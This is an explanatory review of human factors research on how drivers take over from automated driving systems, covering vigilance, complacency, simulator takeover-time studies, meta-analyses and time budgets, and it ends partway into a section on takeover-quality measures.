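# Takeover requests and safety drivers in automated driving: how well people work as the fallback

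## Who is meant to take over, and why watching automation is hard

Automated driving systems steer a car and control its speed for minutes or hours at a time. When they meet something they cannot handle, some can bring the car to safety on their own, but many depend on a fallback, a person in the driving seat who resumes control. This is called a takeover. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run many more experiments since about 2010 on whether people take over fast enough and well enough.

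How hard it is to take over from an automated car depends a good deal on what the person was doing just before. One driver has a car that needs constant watching. Another is allowed to read until a signal sounds. A third is an employee who rides in a test vehicle to catch its errors. These three people face different problems, although all their cars are loosely called "self-driving".

### Three roles and the levels behind them

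The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to a system that can drive anywhere a typical driver could (Level 5). The human role changes most between Levels 2 and 4.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The driver must therefore watch the road and the system at all times and step in at once when needed. SAE calls this partial driving automation; carmakers usually sell it as driver assistance.

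At Level 3, called conditional automation, the system does all of the driving within set conditions, for example in slow traffic on a motorway. The driver may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume control. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from what it calls receptivity. A person can respond to a fire alarm without having monitored it. Similarly, a Level 3 driver should react to a takeover request, or to a burst tyre that drags the car sideways, but need not notice that a door mirror has lost its glass. After the request, the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds". If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane, provided the manufacturer has built in that function.

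Within its set conditions, a Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to safety without a person taking over, so the person in the driving seat is a passenger and may be asleep.

Safety drivers do not fit neatly into this scheme. A company developing a Level 4 system has to test it on public roads before it is good enough to drive unsupervised, so it employs someone to watch the vehicle and intervene when it errs. Under SAE's rules, the level depends on what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, so the test vehicle counts as Level 4 even while a person supervises it constantly. The safety driver's work is much closer to a Level 2 driver's. Uber's test vehicle had a safety driver at the wheel when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

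| Role | Task while the automation drives | What prompts a takeover | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | Watch the road and the system at all times | Mostly the driver's own observation | The error runs its course, unless a separate system such as emergency braking acts |
| Level 3 driver | Stay able to respond; may look away | A takeover request, or an obvious mechanical fault | The car may stop in its lane |
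| Safety driver | Watch the road and the system at all times, as paid work | Mostly the driver's own observation | The error runs its course, unless a separate system acts |

These roles describe what the design requires people to do, which can be quite different from what they actually do. A Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user" in SAE's terms. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, also found a gap between the clarity SAE's levels offer and what the people who use them understand, but concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise.

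### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a driver is watching a video while his Level 3 car drives along a motorway, and a crashed vehicle blocks the lane ahead. The car sounds a takeover request. The driver has to register the sound, look up from the screen to the road, and put his hands on the wheel and his foot on the pedal. He also has to understand the scene, including the wreck, the gap in the next lane and the van coming up behind, and choose between braking and changing lanes. He then makes his first deliberate input, completes the manoeuvre and settles the car back into steady driving.

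Researchers time several of these steps. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, lists four common measures: the time until the driver's gaze first moves, until the eyes reach the road, until the hands reach the wheel, and until the driver intervenes. Most studies report the last of these, called the takeover time.

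In a real car the steps overlap, and drivers may well have their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed across traffic situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. Hands on the wheel are therefore weak evidence that a driver knows what is going on.

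The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the time from the request to "the start of manual driving", but researchers interpret that phrase in two ways. Some measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others, including Liang and colleagues, measure until the first conscious input, which they usually take to be a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 per cent of its travel. Results based on different endpoints are hard to compare.

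Under either definition, takeover time ends before the hard part is over. A driver who wrenches the wheel after 1.5 seconds has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and brakes after 3 seconds, but may well be in more danger. Researchers therefore also assess takeover quality, meaning how safely the person drives after resuming control. They look at how hard the driver brakes and steers, whether the driver checks the mirrors and stays in the lane, and whether the driver crashes.

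### The timing condition

The seconds between the request and the point where the automation can no longer cope, such as a collision, make up the time budget. A takeover can succeed only if

takeover time + manoeuvre time ≤ time budget.

At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres every second, so it travels 167 metres during a time budget of 5 seconds and 233 metres during one of 7 seconds.

Braking takes up much of that time. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, near the limit on a dry road, needs about 69 metres to stop from 120 km/h. At full speed the car would cover those 69 metres in 2.1 seconds, so a driver given 7 seconds must start braking within 4.9 seconds of the request, and a driver given 5 seconds within 2.9. Braking half as hard, which is still firm, doubles the stopping distance to 139 metres, so the driver given 7 seconds must start within 2.8 seconds and the driver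 given 5 seconds within 0.8, which is barely enough time to look up. A lane change may need less road than a stop, but the driver has to know that the next lane is free.

SAE International describes a Level 3 system as one that issues its takeover request in time for the driver to respond appropriately. Its taxonomy classifies systems without imposing requirements on them, and it does not specify how long that time should be. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has listed as research questions how much time is sufficient and what happens when a driver ends up in a time-critical situation that the design was supposed to rule out. Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget as a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Takeover time is difficult to predict because means in the literature range from under one second to almost twenty seconds. Within a study, the distribution usually has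 a long tail of slow drivers, for whom a budget based on the average driver is too short.

All of this assumes a request. In a silent failure the automation makes an error and does not announce it. It may take a lorry for open sky, or follow the wrong line at a fork, and nothing in the cabin changes. The person then has to notice the error unaided, and the condition becomes

time to notice + time to respond + manoeuvre time ≤ time until the collision.

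When there is no takeover request, researchers measure takeover time from the critical event, so it already includes the time the driver takes to notice the problem. That noticing time has no upper limit. If a driver takes 3 seconds to realise that the car is not slowing, the car has travelled 100 metres by then. If the margin was 7 seconds, the driver has 1.9 seconds left to respond, after allowing for the hardest braking. A driver who never notices has no takeover time, so an average over the drivers who did respond leaves that person out.

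Silent failures have also been studied less than announced ones. Safe-D (2021), a university transport research programme funded by the US Department of Transportation, identified this as a research gap and ran a simulator experiment to help fill it. Handling silent failures is a normal part of the job for Level 2 drivers and safety drivers. Level 3 drivers can face them too, because a system can request a takeover only for a problem it has detected. Level 3 drivers are also allowed to be looking elsewhere when a silent failure happens.

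### Vigilance, complacency and the loop

Decades before anyone automated a car, psychologists were studying why people whose only job is to watch for a problem can be slow to notice one.

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more submarine blips the longer they kept watch. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter, their accuracy dropped by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments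 found the same pattern, now known as the vigilance decrement. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

As time passes, watchers in these experiments give fewer correct reports but also fewer false alarms. That pattern often suggests that they can still detect signals as well as before but have become less willing to report them, because they learn that signals are rare and begin to require more evidence. Sensitivity itself seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events. If this carries over to cars, a driver an hour into an uneventful journey may see a stationary lorry clearly but assume that the car is about to brake for it.

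Watching a motorway is a richer task than watching a clock dial, and the evidence on richer tasks is mixed. Some experiments with between 6 and 36 sources to watch found little or no decline in detection over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout. In another study, watching three displays at once made the decline steeper. Irregular timing, which is typical of traffic, makes detection worse because the watcher can never safely rest between events. The vigilance research therefore gives good grounds to expect that people who watch automation will miss things, but it is a less reliable guide to how fast their performance will fall.

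A second line of research examined how well people supervise an automated monitor. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they were meant to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for one group, while its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes for the other. After about 20 minutes, the group with the constant routine was substantially worse than the other group at detecting its failures. The researchers called this complacency, a term that now covers insufficient checking of any automated system, typically because it seldom fails.

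Participants in the experiment were worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, which is a little different from the popular summary that people stop checking reliable machines. This happened only when they had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This suggests that a driver who only watches should do much better than one who also answers messages. But the finding may not carry over to real driving, because four half-hour sessions have to contain enough failures to measure, while a good driving system may go for weeks without one. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Companies therefore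 may not be able to rely on the experience of professional safety drivers to prevent it.

The third finding is that someone who is out of the loop can be slow to decide what to do even after noticing a problem. Being out of the loop means no longer controlling or following a process, and so lacking what human factors researchers call situation awareness, which is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task, automated it to differing degrees with an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists), and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive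 processing, meaning that people take in less when they watch a decision than when they make it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) similarly found that people recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the task themselves.

Losing track of the surrounding traffic is a separate problem from inattention. A passenger can look straight ahead for an hour and still not know whether there is a car in the blind spot, because she hasn't needed to know. The problem affects Level 3 drivers most, because they are allowed to stop following the traffic altogether and must then reassess it within the time budget for taking over.

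### Bainbridge's ironies

Ten years before the complacency experiment, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already brought much of this together, drawing mainly on chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can work out how to automate and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, often the hardest ones, with little thought given to supporting him in them.

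One of those tasks is taking over, and Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the abilities people need to do it. Manual skill fades without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to correct and when. A once-expert operator who has since only monitored the plant may control it like a novice, overshoot, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings on his instruments. Yet people take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more than ordinary skill. Knowledge of the process also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

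A person taking over also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once on an automated plant doesn't have that time and must decide on minimal information. A Level 3 driver has a few seconds to understand the situation.

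The other leftover task is monitoring. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. This claim is stronger than the Clock Test figures support, since they show only a 10 per cent drop. Her deeper argument does not depend on it. If a computer is used because it decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The person monitoring it can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and so has "an impossible task". Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

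Her remedies depended on how fast a failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where the process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and act. In between, thoroughly practised responses may give the operator more time, but they require frequent training on a realistic simulator. She saw no role for the operator in failures that unfold within a few seconds without warning. These need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. She also warned against planting artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

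The comparison with cars is imperfect. Most people who use Level 2 or Level 3 systems still drive by hand for part of every journey, so their skills should fade more slowly than a plant operator's. A car, unlike an aircraft, can also stop, although stopping in the fast lane is unsafe. But drivers have much less time to respond. A plant operator may have minutes, while a driver at 120 km/h with 167 metres of clear road has five seconds.

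### What this predicts for drivers

If these findings carry over to the road, both Level 2 drivers and safety drivers should get worse at supervising automation within about the first half hour, and worse still when something else in the car competes for their attention. Safety drivers' training should protect them less than an employer might hope.

Monitoring should also deteriorate as the automation improves. The complacency experiment supports this only in part, since it compared constant with varying reliability. But vigilance research has found that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and Bainbridge expected poor monitoring of any system that had run acceptably for a long time. This could offset much of the safety gain from better automation. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 km and its driver misses 5 per cent of them, so that one goes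 uncorrected every 20,000 km. Engineers then reduce the error rate to one every 10,000 km, but the driver, who now almost never sees an error, misses 30 per cent. One now goes uncorrected every 33,000 km, so a tenfold improvement in the automation has increased the distance between uncorrected errors by only about two thirds. If attention fell more steeply, the car and driver together could even become more dangerous as the automation improved.

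The predictions for the Level 3 driver, who has no duty to watch, concern recovery after a takeover request. The request should solve most of the problem of noticing, so drivers should respond to it far more reliably than to silent failures. But they still have to work out what is happening on the road. Drivers who use the available time to do this would have long takeover times. Those who act before they fully understand the situation would have short ones, followed by harsh braking, a swerve or a lane change without checking the mirror.

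## Simulator experiments on how many seconds drivers need

Nearly all measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators, where researchers can safely present a distracted driver with a wreck in the road. Many later experiments borrowed their method from *Take over!* (2013), an early study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues. They wanted to know how long before a hazard a Level 3 car must alert a driver who has stopped watching the road.

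### Five seconds or seven

BMW's simulator had a full car body on a moving platform and a 180-degree view. The drivers were BMW employees, averaging about 27 years old. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway while the driver worked on a visual search task, either on a handheld tablet or on a screen in the centre console. A running score encouraged drivers to concentrate on the task. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they did not need to monitor it unless it issued a takeover request.

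The takeover request came after about 14 minutes, as a tone and an icon on the instrument panel. At the same moment, the vehicle in front, which had been blocking the view, swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident blocking the right-hand lane. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit it, and the other half had 7. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, but they had to check the mirror and the blind spot to know that the lane was free. A separate group drove the same road manually at the same speed and encountered the same accident without a warning tone.

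Each person encountered the accident only once, so nobody could learn from an earlier trial. The researchers excluded four of the 32 drivers in the automated group because they had noticed the accident too early. Motion sickness and technical faults reduced the manual group from 17 to 13.

| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
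| First deliberate braking, mean (SD) | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) | – | – |
| First deliberate steering, mean (SD) | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) | – | – |
| Peak acceleration, mean (SD) | 6.81 m/s² (3.29) | 5.67 m/s² (3.94) | 2.89 m/s² (1.52) | 1.78 m/s² (0.46) |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much individual drivers varied around the mean. Peak acceleration combines braking and sideways forces, and a high value means the tyres were close to losing grip.

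Drivers given 5 seconds braked about a second sooner than those given 7 and steered 1.4 seconds sooner, but they drove worse. Three of them made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Peak accelerations in both automated groups were two to three times those of the manual drivers. Most drivers who changed lanes used the side mirror and the indicator, but only a minority looked over their shoulder. Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers in either group could have hit a car in the blind spot if there had been one.

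Drivers with less time responded faster but worse, partly because looking around takes time and a driver in a hurry cuts it short. Drivers with 5 seconds glanced at their mirrors and over their shoulders less often. They also braked more often, which Gold and colleagues interpreted as a way to gain time to find out whether the next lane was free. The manual drivers already knew the traffic around them and more often simply steered past.

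The rest of the answer is mechanical. Liang and colleagues give the mean time to the first deliberate input of either kind as 2.10 seconds in the 5-second group and 2.89 in the 7-second group. Of the two extra seconds, then, drivers spent about 0.8 on getting their bearings and deciding, and kept 1.2 for the manoeuvre. Suppose a driver moves 3.5 metres sideways, roughly one lane, in T seconds, with a sideways acceleration that follows a smooth sine wave. The peak of that acceleration is

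2π × 3.5 / T².

The calculated peak sideways acceleration is 2.6 metres per second squared for the first group, which had 2.9 seconds left, and 1.3 for the second, which had 4.1 seconds left. Drivers with the shorter time budget therefore need twice the sideways force, even though they react sooner. The peaks in the experiment were well above both figures, so hard braking and abrupt steering probably account for most of the difference from the manual drivers.

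The evidence that drivers do worse with 5 seconds than with 7 is weaker than the summary "faster but worse" suggests. The difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), so the remaining evidence is the drivers' glances and the three drivers who stopped or swerved. The evidence for a difference between automated and manual driving is stronger, since that difference was significant at both time budgets, although the manual groups were very small. The automated drivers with 7 seconds reached higher peak accelerations than the manual drivers with 5, despite having slightly more time left when they began to act. They lacked a picture of the traffic at that point, which is the out-of-the-loop problem that Endsley and Kiris had found in the laboratory.

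### Takeovers without time pressure

Many takeovers will be routine, for example when the car nears its motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, noted that researchers had concentrated on emergencies, and tested routine takeovers instead. Their 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h). They monitored the system in one drive and read a newspaper in another. The simulator prompted them to resume control at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, with no obstacle ahead and no deadline.

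Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading. In a later paper, *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues compared these results with published studies of urgent takeovers, in which the median was 2.5 seconds. Without time pressure, the median was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, or roughly 4.6 to 6 seconds, depending on what the driver had been doing.

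The experiment measured how quickly people choose to take over when there is no emergency, so a takeover time of 25.7 seconds does not show that the driver needed that long. People may well finish what they are reading before they reach for the wheel. The results give little indication of how quickly the slowest drivers could have acted in an emergency, but the chosen pace is the relevant one for planning a routine handover. Eriksson warned that a lead time of 7 seconds, which some studies of critical situations had used, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly on an open road. Such reactions are acceptable when the alternative is a crash, but otherwise they create a hazard for the cars behind. Stanton concluded that designers should plan for the full range of drivers instead of working from means and medians.

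### Pooling 129 studies

By 2018 there were enough experiments for Zhang and colleagues to analyze which conditions make takeovers faster or slower. They combined 129 studies, all but five of which used simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds.

That figure combines drivers who were watching the road with drivers who were playing games, and emergencies with routine requests. To separate these influences, Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differed in one respect, such as whether the driver held a device, and averaged the differences in takeover time. This gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but each comparison used only 4 to 17 studies. They then correlated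 the features of all 520 conditions with takeover times, which uses far more data but can confuse one influence with another. Finally, they fitted a regression that estimates several influences at once and accounts for takeovers being generally faster in some studies than in others. The table shows the results as changes in mean takeover time, in seconds.

| Change in conditions | Pairs within a study | Raw difference across all conditions | Regression |
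|---|---|---|---|
| More time, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 | +1.70 | +1.28 |
| Device in the hand | +1.33 | +1.07 | +0.56 |
| Visual task | +0.29 (hands free) | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 | +0.26 | +0.43 |
| Audible request | −1.41 (against visual only) | +0.47 | −0.51 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | – | – |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 | – | – |

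The row for audible requests shows why more than one method was needed. Across all conditions, drivers who heard a sound were slower than those who did not, but within single experiments they were much faster than drivers who only got a visual signal. The results probably differ because the conditions without a sound include many in which the driver was already watching the road, as at Level 2, or felt a vibration instead. Once the regression accounts for such differences, the sound again shortens takeover time.

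All three methods show that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala had drawn in studying braking in ordinary cars. He distinguished how fast a driver can respond from how fast the driver has reason to respond. Drivers who have time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. The average takeover time therefore depends partly on the deadline the experimenter chose, so it doesn't show how many seconds people need.

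The regression works on the natural logarithm of takeover time. Its reference case is a Level 3 car with an audible request and high urgency, whose driver is busy with a visual task on a fixed screen and has no other traffic to consider:

ln(takeover time) = 1.0620 + 0.2850 (Level 3) − 0.2129 (audible request) + 0.0975 (visual task) − 0.4658 (high urgency) = 0.7658

takeover time = exp(0.7658) = 2.15 seconds.

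If the driver holds the device, the sum rises by 0.2310 and the takeover time becomes exp(0.9968) = 2.71 seconds. Adding to the logarithm multiplies the time, so a handheld device lengthens any takeover by the same proportion, 26 per cent. At low urgency, where the reference driver takes 3.43 seconds, the device adds 0.9 seconds instead of 0.56. With other traffic to consider as well, the predicted time is 5.2 seconds.

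After accounting for all these conditions, the regression still leaves much of the variation between studies unexplained, with a between-study variance of 0.136 on the logarithmic scale. A study one standard deviation above the average would therefore have takeover times about 45 per cent longer for reasons outside the model, a bigger effect than that of the handheld device. Zhang and colleagues suspect influences that studies often don't report, such as fatigue, driving speed and the loudness of the signal.

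### Tasks, warnings and traffic in other reviews

Holding a device slows drivers' takeovers mainly because they have to put it down. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite from their own group, moving the arms from a device to the wheel took longer than noticing and understanding the signal. They recommended that drivers not use handheld devices wherever urgent takeovers can occur, and suggested mounted displays instead. In a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that tasks which occupy both the eyes and the mind lengthen takeover time, and that tasks which also occupy the hands lengthen it more.

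A visual warning alone is a poor choice, because a driver who is reading can easily miss it. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found that drivers generally responded faster to vibration than to a visual signal, especially when the task they were doing was visual. Combining vibration with another signal could improve on vibration alone. Drivers often responded faster to signals to the hands than to signals through the seat, though this depended on the situation.

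Refinements to the takeover signal seem to save little time. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Stanton and colleagues had 25 people play a game on a mounted tablet until the seat vibrated and they had to brake or change lanes behind a slow vehicle. In some trials, graphics over the road scene showed whether the next lane was free or which action to take. The graphics did not speed up drivers' first reaction, but they helped drivers choose correctly between braking and changing lanes.

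Sekadakis and Yannis's recent *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* contradicts Zhang and colleagues on two points. Across the 51 studies it pooled, takeover times were 37 per cent longer for urgent requests and about 11 per cent shorter with each step up in traffic volume. Sekadakis and Yannis suggest that heavy traffic keeps drivers more attentive.

Comparisons within single experiments support the older result. Körber and colleagues (2016), whose figures Liang and colleagues reproduce, varied traffic density but gave every driver the same time budget of 7 seconds. Young drivers without a second task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic, and older drivers slowed by a similar amount. The finding on urgency also fits poorly with another result from Sekadakis and Yannis, that each additional second of time budget lengthens takeover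 time by 1.8 per cent. A regression across studies that differ in many ways can easily attribute an effect to the wrong cause. Sekadakis and Yannis agree with the 2013 experiment on takeover quality, finding that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes.

Differences between drivers are harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though some of their studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may take over promptly out of caution or become less absorbed in the non-driving task. In *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe older drivers as generally slower but acknowledge that results on age and gender conflict. They consider the benefit of experience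 with automation much clearer, citing work in which short training kept even novices within safe limits.

### Why averages mislead

The clearest simulator data on slower drivers come from Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76, some of whom read articles or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove, and reported how long it took until 90 per cent had completed each step. For highly distracted drivers the results were:

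| Step | Time by which 90% had done it |
|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switch off the automation | 7–8 s |
| First glance at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Most people had therefore switched off the automation before the slower ones had looked in a mirror. Distracted drivers made these last checks up to 5 seconds later than people driving by hand in the same situations. Even people who had been told to monitor the automation reacted later than manual drivers. The simulated car kept control until the driver switched off the automation, and it would brake to avoid a collision, so these drivers may have felt less hurried than those who faced the wreck in the BMW simulator. Even so, a tenth of them would not yet have taken control when a time budget of 7 seconds ran out.

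The long tail of slow drivers pulls the mean upwards, and in the studies where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two, it was about 12 per cent above the median. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has roughly this lopsided shape. Applied to the steering times of the 7-second group in the 2013 experiment, with a mean of 3.65 seconds and an SD of 1.33, it gives:

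σ² = ln(1 + (1.33 / 3.65)²) = 0.125, so σ = 0.353

μ = ln(3.65) − σ² / 2 = 1.232

share above 7 s = P(Z > (ln 7 − 1.232) / 0.353) = P(Z > 2.02) ≈ 2 per cent.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, and Z is a standard bell-curve variable. The average driver starts to steer with more than 3 seconds to spare, but about one in fifty would not have started by the time the car reached the wreck. If the times followed a symmetric bell curve with the same mean and SD, that share would be only 0.6 per cent.

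If the lane change takes at least 2 seconds, a driver must begin it within 5 seconds, and under the same assumptions about 14 per cent of drivers would start too late. Many of them would have braked first, so not all of them would crash.

This illustration is based on 13 people and is not an estimate of crash risk. With so few drivers, the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.95 to 2.2 seconds, which would change the 2 per cent figure to between 0.4 and 7 per cent. The choice of distribution is also an assumption. Drivers who see a wreck ahead may hurry, which would shorten the tail. The distribution also doesn't cover drivers who have fallen asleep, because it was measured on people who were awake.

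Zhang and colleagues note that a test with a 7-second time budget cannot record a 9-second takeover, and that published means omit drivers who never responded. They found that conditions with longer mean takeover times also had larger standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.82, so anything that slows the average driver probably also widens the gap between average and slow drivers. But they stress that crashes may come from extremes far beyond the range of such data, and they declined to recommend a safe time budget from their analysis.

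### Time budgets can be too short or too long

Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds in the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate. After reviewing 100 articles, they concluded that no fixed time budget can suit all drivers and situations.

The studies disagree partly because they judge takeovers by different standards. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. Yin and Pan (2020) asked older people what they preferred, and they chose 45 seconds over 15. The suitable time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

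The recommended time budgets all far exceed the average takeover time. Liang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and, after subtracting takeover time from the recommended budgets, a mean remainder of 6.00 seconds. Over two thirds of the recommended time therefore comes after the typical driver's first input. This gives drivers time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for those who respond more slowly.

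Long time budgets also have drawbacks. A driver who gets a request long before anything is visible may take it for a false alarm, and Huang and Pitts (2022) point out that this becomes dangerous if the driver decides not to respond. Wu and colleagues add that very long time budgets can reduce trust in the system. Liang and colleagues therefore draw the relationship between time budget and results as an upside-down U, in which results improve as the budget grows past the driver's takeover time, peak, and then slowly decline.

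The evidence is stronger for the short side of that curve than for the long side, because experiments show directly that drivers with too little time brake and steer harshly. On the long side, the decline is mostly in comfort and efficiency, and according to the review, safety levels off without clearly getting worse. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a hypothesis for others to test. On present evidence, a designer unsure how much time to allow would do better to allow too much than too little.

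The car's sensors may not detect a problem early enough to allow a long time budget. At 120 km/h, the system must recognise the problem 333 metres ahead to give the driver 10 seconds, and 500 metres ahead to give 15. A planned exit is easy to anticipate because it is on the map, but a wreck behind a lorry may come into view much later. Tailoring the time budget to the driver, as Liang and colleagues propose, is also difficult. Wu and colleagues found that models for predicting takeover time still handle individual differences poorly, and that models trained mainly on simulator data may not carry over to real roads.

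### What simulators cannot show

Participants in simulator experiments know that a crash can't hurt them. Zhang and colleagues think this may make people respond more slowly than they would on a road, in which case simulators overstate takeover times. It could also make them more willing to swerve without looking, but real fear might make drivers steer more violently than they ever do in the laboratory. The lack of danger could therefore bias the results in either direction, and simulator experiments alone cannot show which.

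Participants also expect a takeover request, which almost certainly makes them faster. Researchers explain the request beforehand, usually let people practise, and then issue one every few minutes or more often. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got one within 45 seconds, and the drivers who saw the overlay graphics got one about every 110 seconds. Even in the BMW experiment, which tested drivers only once, they had already learned what the request looked and sounded like. A good Level 3 system would issue requests far less often on the road.

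In the meta-analysis, drivers were about 1 second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the published averages come from drivers who had already practised. An estimate of 2.15 seconds is probably too low for an unprepared driver in an emergency.

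Experimenters also control what the driver does before the request. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator papers and found that in most of those with a non-driving task, the task was compulsory. Only five let drivers put it aside when they thought they should. On a real road, cautious drivers may look up as traffic thickens, and careless ones may take risks that an ethics committee wouldn't allow in an experiment. Participants also differ from drivers on real roads, since many studies recruited whoever was convenient. Universities often test students, and BMW tested its own young employees.

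Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no second task. They could not separate the effects of these features, so the simulator itself may not be responsible, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality in their regression. Even so, a company could seek a more reassuring figure by running this kind of simple experiment. Only 8 of the 36 papers reported how many drivers crashed.

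Kuehn and colleagues note that simulator times correlate well with times in real vehicles. This means that conditions that slow drivers in a simulator also slow them in a real vehicle, but the times themselves could still differ by a second or more. Simulators are therefore more useful for finding out what slows takeovers, such as holding a tablet or being alerted only by a silent icon, than for deciding how many seconds a car on the road should allow.

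## How well people drive after taking over, and after long automated drives

A driver can take over in time and still drive badly for the next minute. Researchers measure takeover quality in many ways, and which drivers did well often depends on the measure. In most experiments, drivers take over after a few minutes of automation, whereas a Level 3 motorway journey could last for hours and leave the driver bored or half asleep.

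### Measures of takeover quality

Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers from 2009 to early 2020 in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. They sorted the measures of takeover quality into five groups: the margin before a collision, speed and acceleration, position in the lane, steering, and braking. The most common measure, used in 19 papers, was the standard deviation of lane position, which shows how much the car wanders from side to side. Seventeen papers reported the minimum time to collision, and only seven counted collisions.

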